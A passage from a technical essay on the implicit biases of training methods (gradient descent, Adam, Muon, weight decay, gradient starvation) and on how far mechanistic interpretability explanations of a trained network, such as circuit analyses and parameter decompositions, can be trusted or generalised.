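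Other update rules stop at different values. A sign-based method moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, so it keeps a and b equal and stops at (1/3, 1/3). Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which here is always a, and stops at (0.5, 0).

| Fit | Method that reaches it from zero | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Largest weight |
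|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | Gradient descent | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | Sign-based steps | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| (0.5, 0) | Coordinate descent | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | None of these | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each method minimises a different measure of size, and plain gradient descent uses both weights. If we allow a squared error of up to 0.01, both weights are necessary in the network it produces, since removing b raises the error to 0.04 and removing a raises it to 0.64. Neither is necessary if the network is retrained after the removal, because the other weight can grow to compensate, and neither is necessary for the task. Step 3 of the argument therefore fails even if training picks the same fit every time, because that fit can include parts that the task doesn't require.

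The choice is less reliable than it appears from the table, because it depends on the starting point and on the units of the inputs. Gradient descent never changes the quantity a − 2b in this problem, so the starting point determines which fit it reaches. From (0, 0.5) it stops at (0.2, 0.6), where the weaker input supplies most of the output. From a zero start, the two inputs share the output in proportion to their squares, 4 to 1. If we recorded the second input in units a tenth as large, its value would be 10 instead of 1, and its share would rise from 20 to 96 per cent.

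### Cross-entropy and the maximum margin

When a linear model is trained with cross-entropy on separable data, its weights grow without limit, so we ask which direction they grow in. In a yes-or-no problem, an example's margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin, so we compare directions using weight vectors of the same length. The maximum-margin direction makes the smallest margin in the training data as large as possible.

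We can also find this direction by minimizing the sum of the squared weights while giving every example a margin of at least 1. In the two-weight model, this again gives (0.4, 0.2). According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the maximum margin plays the same role in separable classification as the smallest sum of squares does in regression.

Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to this direction because each example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first has about 7 times the influence of the second. When the weights double, the margins become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins affect the weights, which become a combination of those examples' inputs.

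The proof requires a linear model, separable data, a loss with an exponential tail (such as cross-entropy) and a small enough constant learning rate. With more than two classes, it covers almost all separable datasets. The starting weights don't matter in the limit, because they stay fixed in size while the rest of the weight vector grows.

But training approaches this limit very slowly. After t steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the distance. If the two-weight model starts at (0, 0.5) again, its weights are (1.64, 1.32) when the cross-entropy has fallen to 0.01. The ratio b/a is then 0.80, and its limit is 0.5. Getting the ratio down to 0.55 would require a loss of about 10⁻¹¹ and, at a learning rate of 0.1, more than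 200 billion steps. Any real run therefore stops at a fit that still depends on its starting weights.

Natural text also violates the theorem's separability assumption, because the same prefix can continue in different ways. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict which fit a language model reaches on its training text.

### Networks with several layers

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without offsets have this property, and the power is the number of layers. Lyu and Li assume a loss with an exponential tail and a network that already classifies every training example correctly. For ReLU networks they also assume gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because their proof for ordinary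 steps requires a smooth network.

Under these conditions, a smoothed version of the margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, never falls again. The direction of the parameters approaches points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the largest margin. The direction with the largest margin satisfies these first-order conditions, but other directions can too.

The two-weight model gives an example if we write each weight as a product, a = w₁v₁ and b = w₂v₂, as in a network with one hidden unit for each input. With the first unit alone, a margin of 1 needs w₁ = v₁ = 0.71, and the sum of squares is 1. With the second unit alone, it needs w₂ = v₂ = 1, and the sum is 2. Using only the second unit gives half the scaled margin, but it still passes the KKT test. When w₁ and v₁ are both zero, their gradients are also zero, so gradient descent doesn't move towards the better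 solution. Mixtures of the two units fail the KKT test.

This network can represent the same functions as the model with plain weights, but gradient descent selects a different fit. If both units start with equal small positive weights, the first unit's weights grow faster, and its share of the output approaches one. The extra layer changes the bias of gradient descent from spreading the output across inputs to using a single input.

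More than one network can have the largest margin. Two identical units that add 3 each have the same sum of squares as one unit that adds 6, as we saw earlier, so the margin criterion doesn't distinguish between them. Soudry and colleagues expect gradient descent to have further biases that determine which of the tied networks it reaches.

The slow convergence appears in practice too. Lyu and Li trained image classifiers on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes through the data. At a constant learning rate, the scaled margin reached about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the same design reached 0.0012, nearly seven times as much, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

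### The size of the starting weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, show how the bias changes with the scale of the starting weights. They study a linear function whose effective weights are differences of squares, βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², and start every p and q at the same value α, so the output starts at zero. They assume squared error, gradient flow and a run that ends at an exact fit. The fit it reaches then minimises

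Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

For large α, this function is close to a multiple of the sum of squares. For very small α, it ranks fits by the sum of absolute values. Setting its slope proportional to the inputs gives βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ), where ν is the value that makes the fit exact. With inputs 2 and 1 and a correct answer of 1, the results are as follows.

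| Starting scale α | a | b | Squared error if b is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, b is necessary in the network that starts at α = 1 but not in the one that starts at α = 0.1. Both networks have the same data, architecture, loss and training rule.

The view that training finds sparse fits is best supported when the initial weights are small. Small initial weights can also reduce the number of examples needed to predict new data well. If only a few of many inputs affect the answer, that number grows logarithmically with the number of inputs when the initial weights are very small, and proportionally when they are large. But Woodworth and colleagues warn that guaranteeing a nearly sparse fit may require an exponentially small initialization scale α, which can make training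 impractically slow. Small initial weights also don't remove duplicates. If both inputs equalled 1, both weights would be 0.5 at every α by symmetry.

Woodworth and colleagues report a similar transition in experiments with deep ReLU networks, for which they have no exact formula. This result fits the earlier finding that recurrent networks develop more similar dynamics when researchers scale down the output to strengthen feature learning.

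### Adam and Muon

Most large models aren't trained with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, which makes its steps resemble sign-based steps. In *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, Fan and colleagues (2025) proved that, for linear classifiers with several classes, Adam approaches the largest margin possible for a given size of the largest weight. In the two-weight model, this means a = b.

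Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this to a class of multi-layer networks, though their result gives a KKT point rather than the best margin. Their assumptions are demanding. The network must be smooth, which rules out the ordinary ReLU, and the task must have two classes. Training runs in continuous time with a decaying learning rate. They also assume that the direction of the parameters converges and the margin stays positive in the limit, and they leave out the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.

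Using small batches can remove the difference between the fits that Adam and gradient descent select. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example at a time, converges to the same direction as gradient descent. Two runs with the same data and optimiser may therefore select different fits because their batch sizes differ.

Muon, a newer optimiser that has attracted attention for training language models, treats each table of weights as a whole. The singular values of a table are the amounts by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Idealised Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1, so it moves equally far along each of the corresponding directions. Among fits with the same largest singular value, it tends towards the one with the largest margin.

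Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, show that the usual implementation of Muon can select a different direction from the idealised version. In their example, which places the numbers from the two-weight model on the diagonal of a table, gradient descent selects the direction of (0.4, 0.2) and idealised Muon selects the direction of (1/3, 1/3). In practice, Muon divides the gradient by its size plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then approximately equalises the singular values with five rounds of a polynomial. Once the gradient is tiny compared with the constant, the division no longer cancels the gradient's size, and each step is a multiple of the gradient. They prove that Muon then selects the same direction as gradient descent in linear classification on separable data.

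Removing the constant isn't enough to restore the ideal behaviour. With no constant and one round of the simpler cubic polynomial, the example gives weights in the ratio 0.38 to 0.24, which matches neither method.

It isn't clear whether the theorem describes training in practice. For this example, with the default settings but no momentum, its condition on the learning rate allows at most about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result may hold at larger rates, but it only describes training after gradients have nearly vanished. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out of Adam because in practice it is usually negligible throughout training. The two idealisations describe different stages of a run, and a language model may never reach the later one.

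The optimiser can also change the kind of function that a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) analyses two-layer ReLU networks on artificial clusters of points. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary with a suboptimal margin, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible classifier. This doesn't show that Adam is better in general, because results about implicit bias don't by themselves imply that one optimiser generalises better than another (*From Geometry to Generalization*, 2026).

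### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy also affects which parts a network develops, because learning one feature shrinks the error factor and so weakens the training signal for the others. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and a fraction λ also has another, with neither feature occurring outside the class. Under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, they proved that when training stops, the rarer feature alone produces at most λ times the logit of the common one. If λ is 0.1 and training stops at 99.99 per cent confidence, the network assigns at most 72 per cent confidence to an input with only the rarer feature, although that feature identifies the class perfectly.

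They also brightened every photograph of a dog in a training set and darkened every photograph of a cat. A standard network classified altered test images perfectly but scored 43.2 per cent on the originals, worse than guessing. The training images still showed whiskers and ears, but brightness was enough to lower the loss.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. They use a linearised network, whose outputs depend on its parameters in a straight line around their starting values, as in the limit of very wide networks. A feature is then a direction in parameter space. Its strength s measures how much the training outputs change when the parameters move in that direction, and the response z measures how much the trained network relies on it. Feature i starves feature j if

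dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the minimum of the training loss. In words, making one feature stronger lowers the trained network's use of the other.

Their theorem covers a linearised network trained on two classes with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, where the examples slightly mix two features of unequal strength. Under an approximation to the training equations, the stronger feature always starves the weaker one in this setting. The definition of starvation requires weight decay, because without it the loss has no minimum at which to measure the response.

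In their best-known experiment, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units had to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. In one version, no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. In the other, the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could pass through a gap 0.1 wide. The network then relied on the horizontal coordinate alone and drew its boundary very close to the points, although it had ample capacity to learn the curve. Longer training, weight decay, Adam and several other changes did not restore the curved boundary.

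This can be consistent with a bias towards large margins, even though a curved boundary would leave more room around the points. The margin theorems measure the logit relative to the size of the parameters, not the distance from a point to the boundary. Pezeshki and colleagues note that a network can have a large margin in the first sense and a small one in the second.

Starvation, as defined, can be partial, so it is consistent with the two-weight model, in which gradient descent uses both inputs. The stronger input supplies 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the output and the weaker one supplies 0.2. If the stronger input has size s, training from zero gives the weaker input a weight of b = 1/(1 + s²), compared with b = 1 if the stronger input were absent. This weight is 0.5 when s = 1, 0.2 when s = 2, and 0.01 when s = 10, which is small enough to remove without leaving the tolerance. The same split occurs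 under cross-entropy. When 2a + b reaches 5, the inputs contribute 4 and 1, and the weaker one alone would give the right answer a probability of only 0.73. Starvation therefore produces a lean network when one feature is much stronger than the others, but when their strengths are similar, several features each supply part of the output.

A starved feature can still be needed. If a researcher deletes a, the error returns and restores the training signal for b, which then grows to 1.

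As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replace weight decay with a penalty on the logits:

L = Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ŷᵢ²,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and ŷᵢ is the logit. Each example now has a best logit of finite size, about 3.4 if λ is 0.01. The strong feature tends to overshoot this value on some examples and fall short on others, so other features can lower the loss by evening out the logits. In the two-weight model, with only one example, there is nothing to even out, and the penalty leaves the 2-to-1 ratio unchanged.

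| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Logit penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, images altered slightly to cause errors | 30.1 | 67.7 |
| Coloured digits, colour misleading at test | 23.7 | 68.4 |
| Hair colour in photographs, worst group | 40.4 | 83.2 |

The results on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 are the most relevant here, because training accuracy was 99.9 per cent with either loss. The same architecture can evidently reach that accuracy with parameters that give very different results on altered images, though equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal cross-entropy. On the coloured digits, changing the loss lowered training accuracy from 91.1 to 70.0 per cent, so the two networks don't fit the training data to the same tolerance. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test conditions to tune the penalty in that task, and caution that these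 conditions aren't normally available.

### Weight decay and the clean-up phase

Once the loss is low, weight decay might remove whatever the network doesn't need. The usual evidence comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises much later and abruptly. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that learned modular addition this way. They described a general procedure that grew gradually, followed by a clean-up phase in which the parts that had memorised individual answers disappeared.

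Whether weight decay can remove a weight depends on how the parameters combine. If we add the penalty λ(a² + b²) to the squared error of the two-weight model, the best weights become (2, 1)/(5 + λ), so both are smaller but still nonzero. If instead a = w₁v₁ and b = w₂v₂, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the squares of these four factors, its smallest value for given a and b is 2λ(|a| + |b|). Minimizing the error plus this penalty gives b = 0, and with λ = 0.1 it gives a = 0.475.

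This second version also reproduces the delay. Training first reduces the error quickly, using both inputs. The remaining error is just large enough to hold a steady against the decay, but it gives b only half the signal it would need, so b shrinks slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, b halves about every 35 steps if λ is 0.1, and about every 350 if λ is 0.01.

So weight decay can remove one part of a network when another does the same work with a smaller sum of squared weights. This makes clean-up plausible in addition, where a general procedure handles every example with a fixed sum, while memorising needs a larger sum for each additional example. Decay has no such effect on duplicates with equal sums, and it did not help in the experiment with the crescents. Networks that generalise can also differ from one another. Levine notes that networks trained on the multiplication tables of groups,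 of which modular addition is an example, use different sets of representations from one seed to the next. In modular addition, each representation corresponds to a number of times the numbers wind round the circle.

Transformers are usually trained with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaled gradients. Gronich and Vardi cite a result of Xie and Li that any limit AdamW reaches satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising the loss with a cap on the largest weight. An exact fit with every weight below the cap satisfies these conditions even if some weights are redundant. The conditions alone therefore give no reason to expect AdamW to remove redundant weights, although the path that training takes may still remove them.

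### Simplicity and Bayesian learning

A different argument for lean fits comes from Bayesian statistics. Bayesian learning gives every setting a starting probability, called the prior, rather than picking one setting. It then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that setting predicts the data. A kind of solution receives a large share of the probability if many nearby settings predict the data almost equally well.

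Singular learning theory, as Levine describes it, turns this into a measure of simplicity. For a single weight w with loss w², the settings with a loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε. With d such weights, the volume of these settings shrinks like ε^(d/2) as ε falls. If some directions leave the loss unchanged, the volume shrinks more slowly, like ε^λ with λ below d/2, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. This λ is called the learning coefficient and is unrelated to penalty strength. If two kinds of exact fit have coefficients of 1 and 2, then with 10,000 examples Bayesian learning favours the first by a factor of roughly 10,000, ignoring constants.

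A network can have a smaller learning coefficient without having fewer parameters. For example, if a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the loss, which lowers the coefficient. Bayesian learning can therefore favour fits that leave spare units unused, which is close to what the defender of the argument wants.

In one case, gradient descent and Bayesian learning agree exactly. The starting values of a and b are drawn from independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training minimises the squared error. Gradient descent changes the weights only in the direction (2, 1), so the part of the random start perpendicular to that direction stays the same. The resulting fits are centred on (0.4, 0.2) and have exactly the distribution that a Bayesian calculation gives with the same prior. But every fit on this line has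 the same learning coefficient, so the agreement doesn't test whether gradient descent favours simpler solutions.

For networks with several layers, Levine calls the question open. Training does show some signs of a bias toward simplicity. In deep linear networks that start from small, suitably aligned weights, each component of the solution grows as ȧ = 2a(s − a)/τ, where s is its final size and τ sets the unit of time. Starting from 0.001, a component with s = 2 reaches half its final size after 1.9 units of time, and one with s = 1 after 3.5. Training therefore passes through simpler solutions first, but it leaves them as soon as another component can lower the loss, so the early bias need not last until the end of training.

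Researchers can also estimate the learning coefficient around the fit that training has reached by running gradient descent with added noise. In small networks the estimate sometimes jumps during training, apparently when new internal structure forms, though Levine describes the validation so far as preliminary. These estimates measure how degenerate the selected fit is but don't establish that training selected it because of its degeneracy.

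Levine proposes a test case based on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent trained to collect the coin learned to move right, and it kept moving right when researchers put the coin elsewhere. The rules "move right" and "go to the coin" fit the original training data equally well. In a one-dimensional version with a linear model, a theorem shows that which rule gradient descent selects depends on how the inputs are encoded, not on the starting weights. For a nonlinear network of finite width, nobody has a formula for the probability that training selects each rule, even with only two hidden units.

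## What an explanation of one trained network can establish

No theory yet predicts which procedure a deep network will learn, so researchers have to examine the trained network. Their conclusions can range from "this component affects these outputs" to "this is how networks trained this way solve the task". The second claim needs far more evidence than the first, but the two are used interchangeably in the argument from training to mechanism.

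### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a component affects certain outputs. To support it, researchers have to ablate the component and state what they replaced it with and which inputs they tested. A successful probe is not enough. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations, and it can succeed even if the network never uses that information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite earlier work in which probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy even from randomised embeddings.

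A stronger claim is that a circuit suffices for a behaviour. A successful sufficiency test supports this claim only for the inputs, replacement values and level of strictness that the researchers chose. In the largest Pythia model, one set of connections nearly always failed a copying task under a strict test and nearly always succeeded under a looser one. Passing the looser test alone would therefore not justify calling that set a complete circuit.

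The third claim is that a description gives the network's mechanism. Showing that a circuit is sufficient doesn't establish this, because several circuits may be sufficient, and a fragment may work differently when it runs alone. The evidence has to come from the intact network. Changing an intermediate value should change the answer as the description predicts, removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and the description should predict the network's outputs on new inputs, including its mistakes.

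Presenting a map of influences as a mechanism is this third kind of overreach. If A and B both affect C, the map has an arrow from each to C, but it can look the same whether C requires both or adds them up. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) draw such maps for a small language model and point out that a map alone is not enough to compute the model's output.

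The strongest claim is that networks trained in a certain way solve the task by this mechanism. Supporting it requires a sample of separately trained networks and a statement of which networks the sample represents. For example, researchers worked out a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small and later found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium. But Pythia models of every size tested use a different circuit, according to work cited in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026). Generalising from GPT-2 to language models as a whole would therefore have been a mistake, even if the account of GPT-2 was accurate.

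Even the strongest claim doesn't establish that the task requires the mechanism, because training may reach the same kind of fit every time even though the architecture allows others.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Two different explanations of a network can both be correct, such as a list of attention heads and a one-sentence rule that describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Researchers disagree about what to do when incompatible explanations pass the same tests, as happened with the XOR network.

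One option is to accept any explanation that predicts what the network does and lets people control it. The best argument for this pragmatic view is that people want explanations so they can use them. If two explanations give the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters, choosing between them doesn't change any decision. For example, many of the XOR readings differed only in what a gate would do with values that never occur.

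But people often need explanations for inputs they can't list in advance. A researcher who was satisfied with either "move right" or "go to the coin" as an explanation of the game-playing agent would have had no reason to move the coin, which was the only way to tell the two rules apart.

Successful control of a network is also weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems, because it doesn't require the explanation to be correct. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part of their model that was active on emoticons and edited it by hand to make the letter "o" a more likely completion. Knowing what the part did made the edit possible, but they acknowledge that a LoRA update, which learns the change from examples without any explanation, performed better.

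The argument for stricter criteria is that a test should distinguish between incompatible explanations, which disagree about which intermediate values the network computes or where it computes them. If a test accepts two incompatible explanations, passing it gives no reason to believe one over the other, and a researcher who found only one would be overconfident in it.

One objection to a strict criterion is that it can produce a single answer by convention when no single answer is right. Suppose either of two heads can keep a later head switched on. A rule that chooses the smallest circuit and breaks ties in favour of the earlier head always gives one answer, but nothing in the network makes that answer better than the other. Explanations can also appear to conflict because of the vocabulary they use, as when "not both" and "neither" were both correct labels for the same XOR neuron.

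A better way to be strict is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, so that each can rule out alternatives that the others miss. Méloux and colleagues mention a framework for "inner interpretability" that takes this approach. More than one explanation may still pass every test, but those that do would have been checked in more ways.

The right standard depends on the claim. The pragmatic standard is enough to show that a component has an effect or that a circuit is sufficient, because both claims allow for alternatives. A researcher who writes "the mechanism" implies that there is only one, and needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

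### Generalising from one model

Even if researchers agreed on a unique explanation of one network, they would still need a reason to extend it to others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares this problem to sampling in psychology. A psychologist who studies a few people to learn about people in general needs a representative sample. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, and companies and researchers built the available models for their own particular reasons.

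It is also unclear what would count as finding "the same circuit" in a second model. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so we shouldn't expect their numbers to match. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence: two components may have the same function, occupy similar layers, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. A claim can generalise in some of these respects but not others.

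Trott tested this on heads that attend to the preceding word, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the preceding word in English stories, and recorded the highest value in each model. This value rose sharply in all four sizes at around 1,000 training steps, after training on about 2 billion words and pieces of words. The location of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Someone who had studied only one seed could have generalised correctly about when such heads form, but not about where.

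The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that stay low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, so these figures mainly show that the curves share their timing. Trott measured only where the heads direct their attention and cautions that the study didn't investigate their role in the models' predictions. Testing even the weakest of the four claims about these heads therefore still requires an intervention.

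An auditor who wants to know whether a particular deployed model is safe needs a correct explanation of that model and may not care whether it applies to others. Trott accepts that generalisation doesn't matter for that purpose, but replies that most research in the field aims at general claims. Trott takes a practical reason for this aim from Olah and colleagues. If circuits don't recur across models, researchers will have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing. The auditor has the same problem, because the explanation may no longer hold once the company retrains the model.

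### Decomposing the parameters

Circuit searches usually start from parts that engineers defined, such as neurons, heads and layers. If the network's own mechanisms cut across these parts, a search can return several partial answers, none quite right. Parameter decomposition is meant to find the parts as well. Braun and colleagues introduced a version called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. They treat all the parameters of a trained network as one long vector θ* and look for vectors P₁, P₂ and so on that add up to it. A piece of knowledge such as "the sky is blue" might involve neurons in several layers and still be one of these vectors.

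Many sets of vectors add up to θ*, so APD trains the set to lower three losses:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between θ* and the sum of the P's.
- Minimality is the difference between the network's output on an input x and its output when it uses only the k components that matter most for x.
- Simplicity is Σ λᵖ over the components active on x, where the λ's are the singular values of their weight tables and p is between 0 and 1. This approximates a count of the nonzero singular values, which is called the rank.

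A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what each loss contributes. The layer copies its inputs, so its weight table is the identity, and in the data only one input is active at a time. All three of these decompositions are perfectly faithful:

| Decomposition | Components needed per input | Rank of each component |
|---|---|---|
| The whole table, [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 2 |
| [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |
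| [[½, ½], [½, ½]] and [[½, −½], [−½, ½]] | 2 | 1 |

Simplicity rules out the first decomposition and minimality rules out the third, which leaves the second, with one component for each input coordinate. But this choice depends on the data as well as the parameters. If the inputs were always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the third decomposition would need only one component per input, while the second would need two. Two researchers who decompose the same network on different texts could therefore get different parts even if neither made a mistake.

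APD's minimality loss depends on which components matter for each input. Measuring this exactly would require running the network with every combination of components removed, so Braun and colleagues estimated it from gradients. They also sometimes had to train the components to reproduce hidden activations, because otherwise the components could give the right outputs through a different computation. On three toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, APD recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

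Gradients are a weak foundation for larger models, since they underestimate the effect of removing saturated components. APD's test is also too easy to pass, because it removes all the supposedly unimportant components together. If one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, although the network depends on each to offset the other. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which each training text gets its own invented component that reproduces the network's output on that text and is declared unimportant everywhere else. The result fits perfectly, but it is only a lookup table that could be built without looking inside the network.

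Later versions therefore estimate importance by ablation. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, the first of these, trains a second network to predict each component's importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. It then runs the original network with every component scaled by a random factor between g and 1. A component with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The output should stay the same. The lookup table fails this test because components invented for other texts are partly switched back on and change the output. A penalty keeps the importance values as low as the test allows.

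Random factors can still miss components that cancel in large groups. Suppose 50 components each add 0.1 to a logit and 50 others each subtract 0.1. With independent random factors, the total typically moves by only about 0.3. Keeping the first group and removing the second would move it by 5. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search that uses gradient steps to find the factors that increase the error most.

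VPD also splits each weight table into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. Each reads its input along a single direction and writes its output along another. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text. Two subcomponents largely control attention to recent words across several heads, and removing one of them reduced this attention in all the heads that had it. The parameters seem to contain one shared computation, which a researcher who treated heads as the basic parts would have described as several previous-word heads.

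The description is still far from complete. The original model's loss is 2.71, and it rises to 2.94 when only the subcomponents that VPD rates as having any importance for each input are kept. The original model had reached that level after about 12 per cent of its training compute. Removing the subcomponents rated unimportant can also damage the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations and 40.2 after 320 steps. They argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because a strong enough search can exploit noise in parts that the network hardly uses. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which ablations people would realistically want to perform.

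### Do repeated decompositions agree?

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD again on the same network with a different seed. For each vector from one run, they found the most similar vector from the other, then averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a layer using only a few active units at a time.

| Objects compared | Average similarity of best matches |
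|---|---|
| Directions that VPD subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Directions that VPD subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained to reproduce the final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output | 0.81 |

Untrained subcomponents score 0.13 for each direction and 0.01 as a whole, so the two runs agree much more than chance. The score for whole subcomponents is low mostly because the similarity of two rank-one tables is the product of the similarities of their two directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is about 0.25, close to the measured 0.28. Still, an average of about 0.5 per direction is far below what we would see if both runs had found the same parts. It could mean that nearly all the directions match halfway, or that about half match closely and the rest hardly at all. The second case would be much more promising for identifying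 at least some mechanisms.

This disagreement can't come from differences between networks, because both runs decomposed the same trained network. Some of it may come from imperfect optimisation, and some may reflect real ambiguity, which even the strict ablation test allows. For example, if either of two components can produce the answer alone, marking either one as important and the other as unimportant passes every ablation.

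More favourable evidence comes from an experiment in which Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (under a different definition of "in use"), while the number of active transcoder units grew roughly in proportion to the number available. VPD therefore seems to find a stable amount of structure, but it doesn't always divide it up the same way. The transcoders with the best agreement between seeds were among those whose number of active units kept growing, so agreement alone doesn't prove that a decomposition is right.

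Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has a whole space of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. If so, descriptions of individual subcomponents could not support the third claim, about *the* mechanism, but descriptions that hold across all the good decompositions still could.

Of the responses to the uniqueness problem, parameter decomposition is the most direct attempt to find what an ordinary network uses. It describes the trained network in terms of the network's own parameters, without changing them. It is not known whether the method works on models much larger than 67 million parameters.

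### Training a network with few connections

Another response is to make ambiguity less likely during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues described OpenAI models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every optimiser step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. When each neuron has only a few connections, training can't easily spread a computation over many neurons.

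They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target when everything outside it was held at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit from the intact model badly damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the model could not fully replace it.

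The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

A circuit for closing lists in Python gives stronger evidence, because researchers used it to predict a mistake. The model has to write one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a nested one. In the circuit, an attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal across the text, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of nesting. But the average falls as the text gets longer. One bracket in 10 words gives 0.1, while two brackets in 40 words give 0.05, so a long nested list should look less nested than a short simple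 one. Gao and colleagues tested the full model on longer lists, and it failed to close the nested ones correctly, as predicted. Adding stray brackets to an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Both predictions were about how the intact model behaves on new inputs, which is the kind of evidence required to support the third claim.

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the training loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and a lower loss, but training it requires gradients for all the weights, including those that end up as zero. Gao and colleagues call these sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They have also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

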